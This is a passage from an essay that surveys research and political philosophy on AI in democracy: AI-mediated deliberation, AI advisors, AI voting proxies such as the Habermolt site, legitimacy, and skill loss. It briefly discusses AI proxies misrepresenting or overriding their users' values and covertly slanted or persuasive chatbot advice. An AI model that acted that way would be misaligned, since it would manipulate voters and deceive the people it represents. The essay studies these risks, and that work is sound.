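Zaghouani proposes stronger safeguards. Every draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the remaining conflicts of values. Software would link each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by deleting a contribution, regenerating the clause and seeing what changes. The woman worried about teachers could then find out whether her point had affected the text, and challenge any clause that misrepresented her. Human participants would have the final say, with a right of veto. Nobody has yet tested this proposal with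 citizens. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give diversity against endorsement, and Zaghouani suggests that organisers and participants' representatives agree on limits beforehand.

### From five people to a thousand

The case for AI mediation depends largely on scale, since human mediators can already handle groups of five. A modern language model can process a thousand opinions at once, but nobody has shown that the Habermas Machine would work for a group that large. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that seeking endorsement from so many people could produce short, bland statements, and that readers could not easily tell whether a statement relied on opinions the model had invented.

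Its proposed solution is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then within each of ten clusters of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level, but a view could be lost early. If one person at every table wants to keep a local school open and every table's statement leaves this out, the final text will not mention the school, although 100 residents care about it.

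People may also behave differently when a decision is at stake. The participants in the experiments had little reason to lie, but residents deciding where to put a road might misstate their views to pull the statement towards what they want. The machine offers some protection because it uses rankings, which don't let people exaggerate how strongly they prefer one statement to another. Someone could still learn from repeated use which opinions shift the result.

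### Willingness to join a debate run by AI

An AI mediator cannot broaden participation if it discourages people from joining. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people who matched the German adult population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a citizens' debate, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or dealing with disruptive behaviour, with three randomly assigned to a human and three to an AI. Respondents were less interested in joining when an AI performed the task, and they expected a lower-quality debate, with less fairness and less room for diverse views.

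The reluctance was weaker among people who saw AI as beneficial to society or tended to attribute human traits to it, and stronger among those who saw it as risky. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this split a new deliberative divide, because it does not follow the familiar gaps in education and social background. If an AI-run assembly mainly attracted people who like AI, it could match the population on age and class and still be unrepresentative, especially when it discussed technology.

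The respondents judged a description of AI mediation, and people who have tried it tend to be more positive. Participants on Stanford University's online deliberation platform rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with human moderators. In the British experiments, participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and most still liked the process. But people who strongly dislike AI probably seldom volunteer for such studies, so trying AI mediation may reassure mild sceptics without getting the strongest opponents to take part.

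### AI advisors inside an assembly

Members of a citizens' assembly usually question experts, but the virtual assembly in Britain skipped this stage, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If the opinions it receives rest on false beliefs, its statement may too. Špecián proposes using language models in place of the experts. He imagines an assembly of several hundred elected representatives who would consult AI systems, then deliberate and vote by majority. Only people would take part in the deliberation and the vote.

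In his view, AI advisors would make expertise easier to obtain and use. Human experts are scarce, especially in poorer countries, and they often speak in technical terms and stay within their own discipline. An assembly drafting rules for AI, for example, may need knowledge of computer science, economics and law. Each member could question a model for as long as she liked and ask it to connect these fields. Members would also form their views more independently than if they all sat through the same hearing, which should make a majority vote more reliable.

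Špecián worries more about values than about invented facts. An advisor has to choose what to emphasise, so its developer's priorities could influence the assembly's decisions without anyone having voted for them. He expects debate to expose some of these assumptions and voting to cancel out the remaining errors if they are random. He also recommends giving the models democratically approved rules of conduct, training members to question them, and using several independent models that criticise one another and write dissenting opinions.

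The proposal's weak point is its assumption that errors are random. Members who privately consult the same model may make correlated errors, and consulting several models would help less than Špecián hopes, because different models often make the same mistakes. Dissenting opinions look more useful, because they give members arguments to examine. The proposal would also need adapting for randomly chosen citizens, because Špecián cites evidence that politicians deliberate better than ordinary citizens to argue that an elected assembly would be harder for models to manipulate than a general electorate.

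### How to build a proxy

In all these designs, the citizen still reads, writes and votes. An AI proxy removes that work. Its builder first collects information about the citizen, such as answers to policy questions, past votes or an interview transcript. A language model then estimates the probability that she would support a new proposal. The builder can either include her information in the model's instructions each time or train the model further on people's past choices. Such training can make predictions more accurate, but a model trained on climate votes may predict votes on executive pay poorly.

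Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, set out the arithmetic for an investment fund, where a person's voting power depends on how much she has invested:

estimated support = Σ vᵢ × Pᵢ

Here vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund, Pᵢ is the predicted probability that she would vote yes, and the sum runs over all investors. In a public election, every citizen would have the same v.

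The way a system counts predicted votes can decide the outcome. Suppose three investors own 45%, 35% and 20% of a fund, and their predicted probabilities of voting yes are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighted by ownership, the estimated support is 58.5%, so the proposal passes. If the fund instead turns each prediction into a definite vote, only the largest investor votes yes, and the proposal fails with 45%. Using probabilities preserves the uncertainty about each person, while definite votes are closer to what an election would count.

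### How accurately proxies predict votes

The main study of proxies for citizens is *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024). According to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), it found that proxies built on language models predict a person's individual policy choices more accurately than the person's political orientation does. This shows that the proxies capture something more specific than whether someone is on the left or the right, but political orientation is not a demanding standard, since many people disagree with their own side on some issues.

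Other studies that Fulay and colleagues review had similar results. Language models accurately predicted a person's votes on new policy statements from her earlier votes, and the models' stated confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. Models also predicted survey answers better after long interviews with the respondents. Without such personal detail, they were more accurate for majority groups than for minorities and sometimes produced caricatures.

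Even imperfect proxies could reflect public opinion better than an election with low turnout. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens support a proposal, but only 30% of the supporters vote, compared with 50% of the opponents. The proposal loses by 18 votes to 20. If everyone had a proxy that voted the way they would 80% of the time, the proposal would win by 56 to 44.

But average accuracy is not enough. If the proxies were right for 95% of opponents and 75% of supporters, they would be right for 83 people instead of 80, yet the proposal would lose 47 to 53. Before anyone used proxies in a real vote, an auditor would have to measure their accuracy separately for each side and each social group, which on a new question would require asking a sample of citizens directly.

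### Proposals for shareholders and voters

Fulay and colleagues think that shareholder votes would be a good place to try AI proxies. Fund managers vote on behalf of millions of small investors whose views they barely know. Some funds now let investors choose a general voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible took part in a pilot by the American fund company Vanguard. Others have proposed assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, which would leave out almost all investors. An AI proxy could vote on hundreds of proposals a year and still reflect one person's particular views, such as general support for climate measures with an exception for her own industry.

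They also suggest that a proxy might eventually vote as the investor would if she had time to study each proposal, much as in Brennan's enlightened preference voting. This is much harder to test than ordinary prediction, because researchers can compare a proxy's forecast with an investor's actual vote but have no record of how she would have voted after weeks of study. If the proxy departed from her stated wishes, neither she nor an auditor could easily tell whether it had reasoned well on her behalf or replaced her values with its own.

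Shareholders also have protections that citizens lack, since investors in a fund usually share an interest in good returns and can sell if they are unhappy. Few citizens can leave a country whose proxies misrepresent them, so success with shareholders would be only partial evidence for using proxies in politics.

Other proposals go further and would have AI vote for citizens. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that learns a citizen's views, votes for her when her position is clear and asks her when it is not. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, and voters could choose among many versions of a policy instead of accepting or rejecting one. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on legislation. According to the excerpt, equal access to proxies would help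 poorer citizens, who vote less often.

In *Democracy on Mars 3*, Tantum Collins, who also worked on the Habermas Machine, contrasts this kind of representative with an AI that only advises voters. He notes that an advised voter still chooses among options that someone else put on the ballot. Personal representatives could write the policy together, so no one else would set the agenda, and each could have equal bargaining power. He objects, however, that such a system only adds up the preferences of isolated individuals, while democracy should also create mutual respect and a common identity. The Pirate Party's liquid democracy therefore has one advantage over AI proxies, since delegating to another person at least maintains a relationship between citizens.

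### What happened on Habermolt

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about her views. It then writes an opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement and recalculates the result whenever anything changes. The user can edit or withdraw anything her agent has written, and a weekly email shows her the action most likely to have misrepresented her. When the team analysed the site, it had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions.

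Agents acting alone produced opinions that were too alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means practically the same, opinions in the same debate averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when users were first interviewed on the topic. The interview average comes from only 33 opinions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of them had substantial memories of their users. Agents with longer memories were no more distinctive, and agents that users ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Low and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that agents express the model's default view of a topic instead of what they know about their users.

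If thousands of AI proxies fell back on the same default, it would undermine their main promise. A debate that seemed to include thousands of citizens would mostly repeat one model's views, and the proxies' errors would be as correlated as if everyone had followed the same advisor.

Users rarely corrected their agents. Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. A correction usually changed the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but not the opinions it had already given in similar debates. The user of an active agent could therefore have dozens of old mistakes to find and fix by hand.

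Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement. Statements that best represented the agents' views tended to be vague, and those that specified who should act, or by when, lost support. Language models judged the statements, so the result needs to be confirmed with the users themselves.

### Unequal influence among agents

A proxy that has a perfectly accurate account of its owner's views may still argue for them badly. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran 5,947 debates in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Agents had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less.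 A citizen who writes more effective instructions or uses a better model could therefore gain more power than her neighbour, although each has one proxy.

The researchers then asked 746 Americans to try three ways of making such a decision. In one, they joined a debate with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and debated on their behalf. In the last, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of ten when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the policy. People rated the agents about as fair as direct participation. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

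The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because people who spoke for themselves had to keep up with AI opponents that wrote quickly. Nobody in the study debated with other people. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split.

### Where proxies break

**Views that change.** Citizens often change their minds during a debate. In the American experiment, people who spoke for themselves changed their preferred budget by 15.4 percentage points on average, and those who sent an agent by 13.9. A proxy that meets a good argument can keep its owner's original view, in which case it is only casting her vote in advance, or it can change its position, in which case it may support something that she has never heard a reason for and does not believe. When a user edits an opinion, Habermolt cannot distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of mind. Low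 and colleagues suggest asking her, since only a mistake casts doubt on the agent's earlier opinions.

A citizen who has never thought about regulating deep-sea mining has no opinion for a proxy to predict. The proxy can only extrapolate from her other views, which may conflict if she cares about both wildlife and cheap batteries. AI Frontiers proposes that the proxy guess her answer and check it with her, and that she decide how often it asks. But if a ballot had 300 questions and the proxy asked about one in five, she would still have 60 to answer. The method also works only if the proxy can detect when its guesses are uncertain. Habermolt's agents joined only debates where they judged their memory sufficient, and their opinions were still too alike, so an agent's own confidence may be a poor safeguard.

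**Consent.** Habermolt's users agreed to have an agent, but they may have been unaware of most of the debates it joined. Few revised anything, which might mean that they approved of what their agents wrote or that they never read it. Slater's requirement that citizens regularly authorise decisions would rule out treating this silence as consent. A proxy could instead ask for approval before each vote, but that would use up much of the time it was meant to save. Habermolt can recalculate a result after a late correction, but a referendum closes on a fixed date, after which a citizen could not take back a vote that her proxy cast wrongly.

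AI Frontiers suggests that proxies could also speak for children, animals and future generations when legislators debate policy. These groups cannot consent to being represented, and none except perhaps older children could correct a proxy that misrepresented them, so whoever wrote its instructions would gain an extra voice in the debate.

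## Whether decisions made on AI advice are still legitimate

If AI proxies decided a referendum, the result would bind citizens who had never seen the question. Ordinary elections also bind people against their wishes, since those who voted for the loser must obey the winner's laws. A decision is legitimate only if the people it binds have good reason to accept it, and the majority's accuracy is a doubtful reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* points out that if a majority had authority because it was almost certainly right, the losers would have to change their minds as well as obey. In practice, many losers still think they were right and accept the result anyway. Philosophers disagree about why they should accept it, and their answers have different implications for votes cast on AI advice.

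### Equal standing

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) argues that, since citizens disagree about justice, a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. He calls this principle public equality. When people disagree about a law, a society can do this by giving everyone an equal say. A citizen who then evades the law because he thinks it unjust claims more right than others to settle a shared question. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, similarly argues that citizens should obey such a law because everyone had an equal say and disobeying fails to respect that equality.

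Because a majority's authority comes from equality, a majority loses it by clearly violating equality. Christiano thinks, for example, that a legislature's decision to bar one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two has no authority, however large the majority behind it.

Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014) defends democracy as part of a society in which nobody ranks above anyone else, not as a way to give people what they want or make them self-governing. Laws rest on force, and whoever controls the use of force can usually control other kinds of power too, so citizens with more say over the law have a higher status than the rest.

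On these accounts, a vote cast on AI advice counts as much as any other, since nobody has to earn an equal say by reasoning well. But equal votes do not guarantee equal power. Christiano argues in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* that citizens also need informational power, which includes the ability to work out which policies serve their interests and moral aims. He compares a voter without it to someone who has a car but doesn't know how to drive or where to go. An honest advisor can therefore make citizens more equal, while a slanted one transfers some of their power to whoever controls the advisor.

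### Freedom from arbitrary power

The philosopher Philip Pettit revived republicanism, a tradition with roots in ancient Rome. In his view, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may live much as he likes, but only for as long as the master allows it. A state avoids dominating its citizens if they control how it uses its power.

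According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anna Stilz takes the related view that citizens remain free under laws that come from everyone and apply to everyone, because they are not obeying any one person's private will. The difficulty is that people who lose a vote still live under the will of the majority.

A voter who trusts an AI advisor is not dominated by it, since she can ignore its advice. The greater worry is a company that can change the advice millions of people receive without telling them. If enough of them followed it, the company would influence the laws for everyone, including people who never use a chatbot. For Pettit, the question would be whether rivals, auditors or courts could stop the company, even if it had never used this power. The company must also be able to change people's views. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, covert arguments hardly changed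 users' views, but a company is more likely to sway people who ask how to vote.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

Another group of philosophers holds that a law is legitimate only if its supporters can justify it to everyone subject to it. Habermas thought legitimate laws must be able to win the assent of all citizens through a properly organised process of discussion. John Rawls added that individual citizens have a duty to be ready to defend their votes on important laws with reasons that others could accept.

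A vote cast on AI advice can fail this standard. A voter who supports a pension reform because "the chatbot recommended it" has not given her neighbour a reason he can examine. She could give him one by explaining that the reform would keep the pension fund solvent for another 20 years, even if she learned this from the chatbot.

Critics reply that reasonable people rarely agree on which reasons are acceptable. Christiano adds that citizens who set aside their deepest convictions for others' sake must then live in a society they think is badly organised, which is also an imposition. It is easier to defend the weaker requirement that supporters of a law state their reasons in public and that opponents can answer them. Like Slater's condition, this requirement can be met even if a few voters cannot explain their choice.

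### Danaher's argument about rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that algorithms can undermine legitimacy even while they improve decisions. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, which limits how people can take part. He wrote before chatbots became popular, and his examples include software that selects taxpayers for audit.

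Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts. If only procedure mattered, a respectful and inclusive process could justify a decision that was clearly going to end badly. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
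2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

One objection to the first premise is that people may need only a rough understanding. Taxpayers could know that a program picks out likely evaders without knowing which factors it uses. Danaher replies that a state that regards its citizens as moral equals may not use force against them on that basis. Citizens don't need to know every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead to a decision.

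The second premise would fail if engineers could build systems that people understand, but Danaher gives several reasons why this is difficult. Companies protect trade secrets, and governments don't want people to game their systems. Machine-learning programs develop their own rules from data, so even their programmers may be unable to explain a result. New programs also run on top of older ones, and the outcome depends on how they interact.

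He expects the threat to grow gradually, because each step brings a benefit. Amazon's warehouse software, for example, puts products wherever there is free shelf space, which saves room and time. The workers know why it does this, but they can no longer find anything without its directions.

Danaher does not recommend abandoning algorithms. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and with care they may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He considers letting humans review the algorithms' decisions, but doubts that this would be enough. Reviewers can't check a system they don't understand, and if only experts understand it, citizens have to defer to the experts, which brings back the problem of epistocracy.

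*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity destroys legitimacy only when it leads those in power to breach their obligations to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. This is persuasive for an imagined machine that rules alone. In real cases, officials choose the software and companies run it, and both owe the public an explanation of what they have done.

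### Private advice, drafted statements and proxies

Danaher's argument is weakest when applied to private advice, because an election remains easy to follow even if every voter consults a chatbot. The candidates campaign in public, citizens mark their own ballots, and anyone can understand how officials count them. The only opaque part is how some voters make up their minds, which was also opaque before chatbots.

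Danaher is sceptical that private AI assistants could help citizens understand the other algorithms that govern them. Most people cannot build an assistant, so they would depend on those who can. He also points to chess, where teams of people and computers were the strongest players when he wrote. Top human players could be a handicap in these teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. If assistants help most when people defer to them, citizens could end up receiving their assistants' wisdom instead of shaping their own future. Politics, unlike chess, has no agreed measure of success, so a voter has less reason to assume that deferring will lead to better decisions.

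He also argues that taking part in public decisions requires conscious understanding. A voter who copies a recommendation is like someone who gets the right answer from a calculator without following the steps. This doesn't apply to a voter who asks a chatbot what a measure would do and then weighs the answer.

AI-drafted statements let people participate fully but make it harder for them to understand how the result was reached. People who used the Habermas Machine could read the final text but could not tell why the machine had discarded other drafts. If the statement only starts a public debate, other citizens can point out what is missing. If a city council adopted it as policy, residents would need a way to trace each clause to its sources and challenge it, as Zaghouani proposes.

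Both parts of Danaher's argument apply to AI proxies. The citizen takes no part in the vote and may not know that it happened. If she asks her proxy why it voted that way, its answer may not describe how it reached the decision. People on the losing side are also worse off. After an ordinary election, they can ask their neighbours why they supported the other party and try to change their minds before the next one. If proxies had voted, the neighbours might not know why their votes went to that party.

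### Voters have always relied on others

Defenders of AI advice can reply that democracies have never required voters to have good reasons. A citizen may vote for a candidate because her father did or because she likes the candidate's voice, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking. If such votes do not make an election illegitimate, it is hard to see why votes based on a chatbot's summary of the candidates' records should.

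Christiano's work supports this reply. Most people have little time for politics, so in his view citizens should choose society's aims and leave experts to work out how to achieve them. Citizens learn which politicians share their aims from parties, unions, newspapers and friends. He compares this reliance on others to taking medicine on a doctor's advice, where the patient acts on good information that only the doctor has. A voter who decides she wants cheaper housing and asks a chatbot which party would deliver it has already done the citizen's part. The comparison holds only if the chatbot doesn't influence her aims, which is hard to guarantee because political advice usually mixes facts with values.

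Rawls might object that this voter still owes her fellow citizens a reason, but a voter can neglect a duty without making the result illegitimate. Someone who votes to spite a neighbour does wrong, yet officials are still right to count the vote. The reply therefore succeeds for individual votes. It is less convincing when millions of voters rely on the same few advisors, because those advisors may differ from parties and newspapers in ways that affect everyone.

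### Scale, opacity and ownership

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, examine AI that uses personal data to shape people's behaviour. They argue that the usual objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger when applied to the whole system than to its dealings with one person. Voting advice is similar. A single slanted recommendation does little damage, but an advisor with ten million users would move 10,000 votes if it changed the vote of one user in a thousand. Television and newspapers also reach millions, so scale alone does not make AI different.

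Christiano doubts that opacity makes decisions based on AI advice illegitimate. He finds the workings of algorithms obscure, but he also doesn't know how campaign professionals design their advertisements. This is a fair point about hidden calculations, but a chatbot's advice is also private, and citizens cannot debate reasons that never become public. Regularly publishing a chatbot's answers to standard questions would help, even if nobody understood how the model produced them.

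Ownership raises a harder problem. *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) criticises theories of legitimacy that look only at the state, because technology has given great wealth and power to a few corporations that no electorate has authorised. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, also lists a shift in power and wealth as a possible threat to democracy's foundations. This matters for political information because, as Christiano explains, spreading it widely is expensive, so the well-off pay for most of it, and on average they want less redistribution than poorer citizens do.

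Newspaper owners have long had such power, and some have used it crudely. But most readers know which side their paper is on, and many choose it for that reason. People tend to choose a chatbot because it writes good emails or code, then ask it about politics as well.

The power of an AI advisor's owner is a problem even if the advice is good. Pettit would object to a power that nobody can check, and Christiano and Kolodny to the owner's far greater influence over common decisions. These objections do not imply that every election with AI advisors is illegitimate, just as biased newspapers did not invalidate every election. They become more serious as more voters defer to the same company. Public ownership would not necessarily solve the problem, because a government would then control the advice that voters use to judge it.

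### Unequal access to good advisors

Christiano builds on Downs's account of rational ignorance to explain why some citizens are easier to manipulate. How well people can inform themselves depends partly on what they have already learned without effort. Employers learn about law and politics at work and from friends with similar jobs. Employees who only follow orders and have no union learn much less this way. This makes them worse at judging which sources to trust, so a message that informs others can manipulate them.

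AI advisors could narrow this gap because they explain politics cheaply and in plain language. In Atkinson and Saproza's German study, voters with the least interest in politics stood to gain the most. But better-off citizens may pay for better models and have more time to check the answers. Christiano accepts unequal political power only if the arrangement gives the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have. An advisor that helps everyone can still fail this test if it helps better-off citizens more.

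Suppose one party best serves 100 poorer voters and its rival best serves 100 richer voters. Without AI, 55 of the poorer voters and 70 of the richer ones pick the party that serves them best, so the richer voters' party wins by 115 to 85. Now suppose the poorer voters use a free AI advisor and the richer voters use a paid one, and 65 of the poorer voters and 90 of the richer ones pick the party that serves them best. Both groups choose better, but the richer voters' party now wins by 125 to 75. If everyone had an advisor that led 80 voters in each group to the party that serves them best, the parties would tie.

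It is unclear how large the gap is in practice. Liberties tested only the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungary, so its results cannot show whether paying users would have received better advice. Christiano's remedy is to give people more say at work, since those who have it learn more about politics. That knowledge would also help them judge what an AI advisor tells them.

### An experiment on losers' consent

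"Losers' consent" is political scientists' term for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. They recruited 181 American adults online, selected to include liberals, moderates and conservatives. Everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic workers over foreign applicants.

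The researchers varied two things independently, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people. About half the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, work and political views. About half also explored a chart of people the AI had interviewed, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. The model's predictions were 82% accurate. Chart users had to open at least three profiles, from the low, middle and high parts of the scale, and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. The remaining participants saw only the proposal and the decision.

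Every decision went against the participant's own vote. To make this believable, the researchers chose which profiles appeared on the chart, so that a supporter of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and vice versa.

People who used the chart reported more trust in the decisions, by 0.71 standard deviations, and a better understanding of how the group had reached them, by 0.77. They were also more willing to abide by the decisions (0.34) and felt more strongly that their input mattered (0.29), but these two effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their support for the proposals did not measurably change, so a change of opinion does not explain why they accepted the decisions more readily. They were not clearly more willing to engage with the other participants.

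The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also weakened the effect of the chart, which increased trust by only about 0.18 among those who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly when they lost. A government that uses AI to ask people for their views may therefore disappoint them more if it overrules them.

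The experiment cannot show that AI was necessary, because the comparison group received almost no explanation and a well-designed page of written arguments might have worked too. It also did not test voting advice, and no real law depended on the result. Still, it suggests that people on the losing side of a decision are more willing to trust it when they can see who disagreed with them and why.

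### Perceived and moral legitimacy

Fulay and colleagues measured whether people considered the decisions legitimate, which does not establish that they were. Some participants suspected that the vote percentages were not real, though one of them felt reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had fixed every result in advance. Fixing the results is reasonable in an experiment, but a government that did so would gain its citizens' trust without deserving it.

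People can also distrust a legitimate process. Losers may reject a fair election because a politician has told them it was stolen. The Germans who expected a debate run by AI to be less fair were making a prediction, and the debate might have treated them fairly. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticizes writers on automated decisions for often invoking legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy. As a result, evidence that people trust a system can be mistaken for evidence that it deserves their trust.

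Perceptions still matter, because a democracy needs losers to give up power peacefully and obey laws they opposed. They also matter in Christiano's theory, which holds that citizens must be able to see that society treats them as equals. A procedure must therefore be fair, and citizens must be able to check that it is. The participants in the experiment had no way to find out whether a procedure had cheated them. Citizens can watch officials count the ballots in an ordinary election, but they cannot yet check whether a company has tilted the advice that millions of voters received.

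## What citizens may lose in skill, understanding and responsibility

Voters may become less able to govern themselves even when elections are fair and the advice they receive is honest. Critics of delegation fear that citizens will lose the skill of working through a political question, their understanding of why one answer is better than another, and their responsibility for judgments they make together. Some of these fears are much older than AI.

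### Participation as education

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a despot of superhuman ability who managed every public matter well, and asked what sort of people his subjects would become. With no public decisions to make, he thought, they would have little reason to think beyond their private affairs, and their minds would weaken even if the country was well run. Mill valued jury service and unpaid local office because they made ordinary people weigh interests other than their own.

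The political theorist Carole Pateman revived this argument in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She argued that people learn to take part in politics by taking part in decisions of any kind, above all at work. She drew on surveys in which workers who had a say in their workplace were more confident that they could influence politics. Political scientists call this confidence political efficacy.

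Voting is only a small part of a citizen's political education. Mill wrote in 1840 that a political act performed once every few years, for which nothing in daily life prepares the citizen, leaves his mind much as it was. By that reasoning, a voter who follows a chatbot's advice on election day loses little of that education, but she loses more if the chatbot also replaces the reading and arguing she would have done beforehand.

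Critics also doubt that participation educates citizens. Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* that political activity more often makes people hostile and partisan than wise. Citizens who take part tend to know more about politics, but this may be because well-informed people are more likely to take part.

AI could also replace political practice outside elections. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), practical help with finding information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations with AI. Much of it involved the paperwork that public programmes require of citizens. Someone who lets a chatbot write her appeal to the housing office may learn less about how the office works, but without help she might not have appealed.

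### Whether relying on AI weakens people's own abilities

Nobody has measured whether years of AI advice make people worse at political judgment. Studies of mathematics, medicine, programming and writing offer only analogies, but they show how such a loss might happen.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), had 1,222 participants. In the first part, some American participants worked on 12 fraction problems with the chatbot GPT-5, and others worked alone. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of them, and those who had worked alone solved 74%. The chatbot users also skipped more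 problems, 20% against 11%, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass this test by copying from the chatbot, so more of them stayed in the AI group. A second experiment tested everyone's ability before the chatbot appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank, with the AI group at 71% and the others at 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment tested reading comprehension, which is closer to what a voter does with a ballot guide, and also found that people did worse once they lost the AI.

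The harm in the second experiment was concentrated among people who had asked for answers:

| How participants used the AI | Problems solved without it | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 89% | 7% |
| Control group without AI | 77% | 7% |

These groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but the participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison does not prove that copying caused the decline. People who copy answers may care less about the task. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants used AI more when asking for help cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse after the researchers took the AI away.

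Earlier experiments by Shen and Tamkin on programming and by Kosmyna and colleagues on essay writing also found signs of weaker learning among AI users, but had few participants. Bastani and colleagues found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A tutoring version designed to support students' own reasoning reduced the harm.

Medicine offers some evidence on whether using AI weakens skills that people already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced Polish specialists who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths, the specialists found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two three-month periods and did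 not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the decline.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The less experienced doctors found a sizeable growth in 31.9% of patients before using the software, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers could not distinguish the first figure from the last. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. A small Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that trainees taught with such software performed better in their later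 examinations.

These doctors perform hundreds of examinations a year and have a good deal of skill to lose, while most voters compare candidates only every year or two and may never have become good at it. Voters therefore have less to lose, but each election they delegate to an AI removes a larger share of their practice. The fraction problems each had one right answer, which the experimenters showed to anyone who got it wrong. Voters rarely get such a correction, so they might not notice their skill declining.

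### Right answers taken on trust

A voter can keep her skills without using them. The philosopher Alison Hills explains what is wrong with this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why.

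Hills describes understanding why something is wrong as a set of abilities to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, and work out what the same reasons imply in a similar case. These abilities let people justify themselves to others and act for the reasons that make an act right. Hills concludes that adults who can think through a moral question should not simply take the answer from someone else, though she does not object to advice that helps people think.

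In 2024, Californians voted on Proposition 36, which raised penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Suppose a voter rejected it because her advisor told her the penalties were unjust. If a later measure proposes longer sentences for repeated violent crime, she cannot tell whether the same objection applies and has to ask again. Hills's argument covers only the moral part of the question. A voter with a reliable estimate of how many people a measure would send to prison does not need to work out the number herself.

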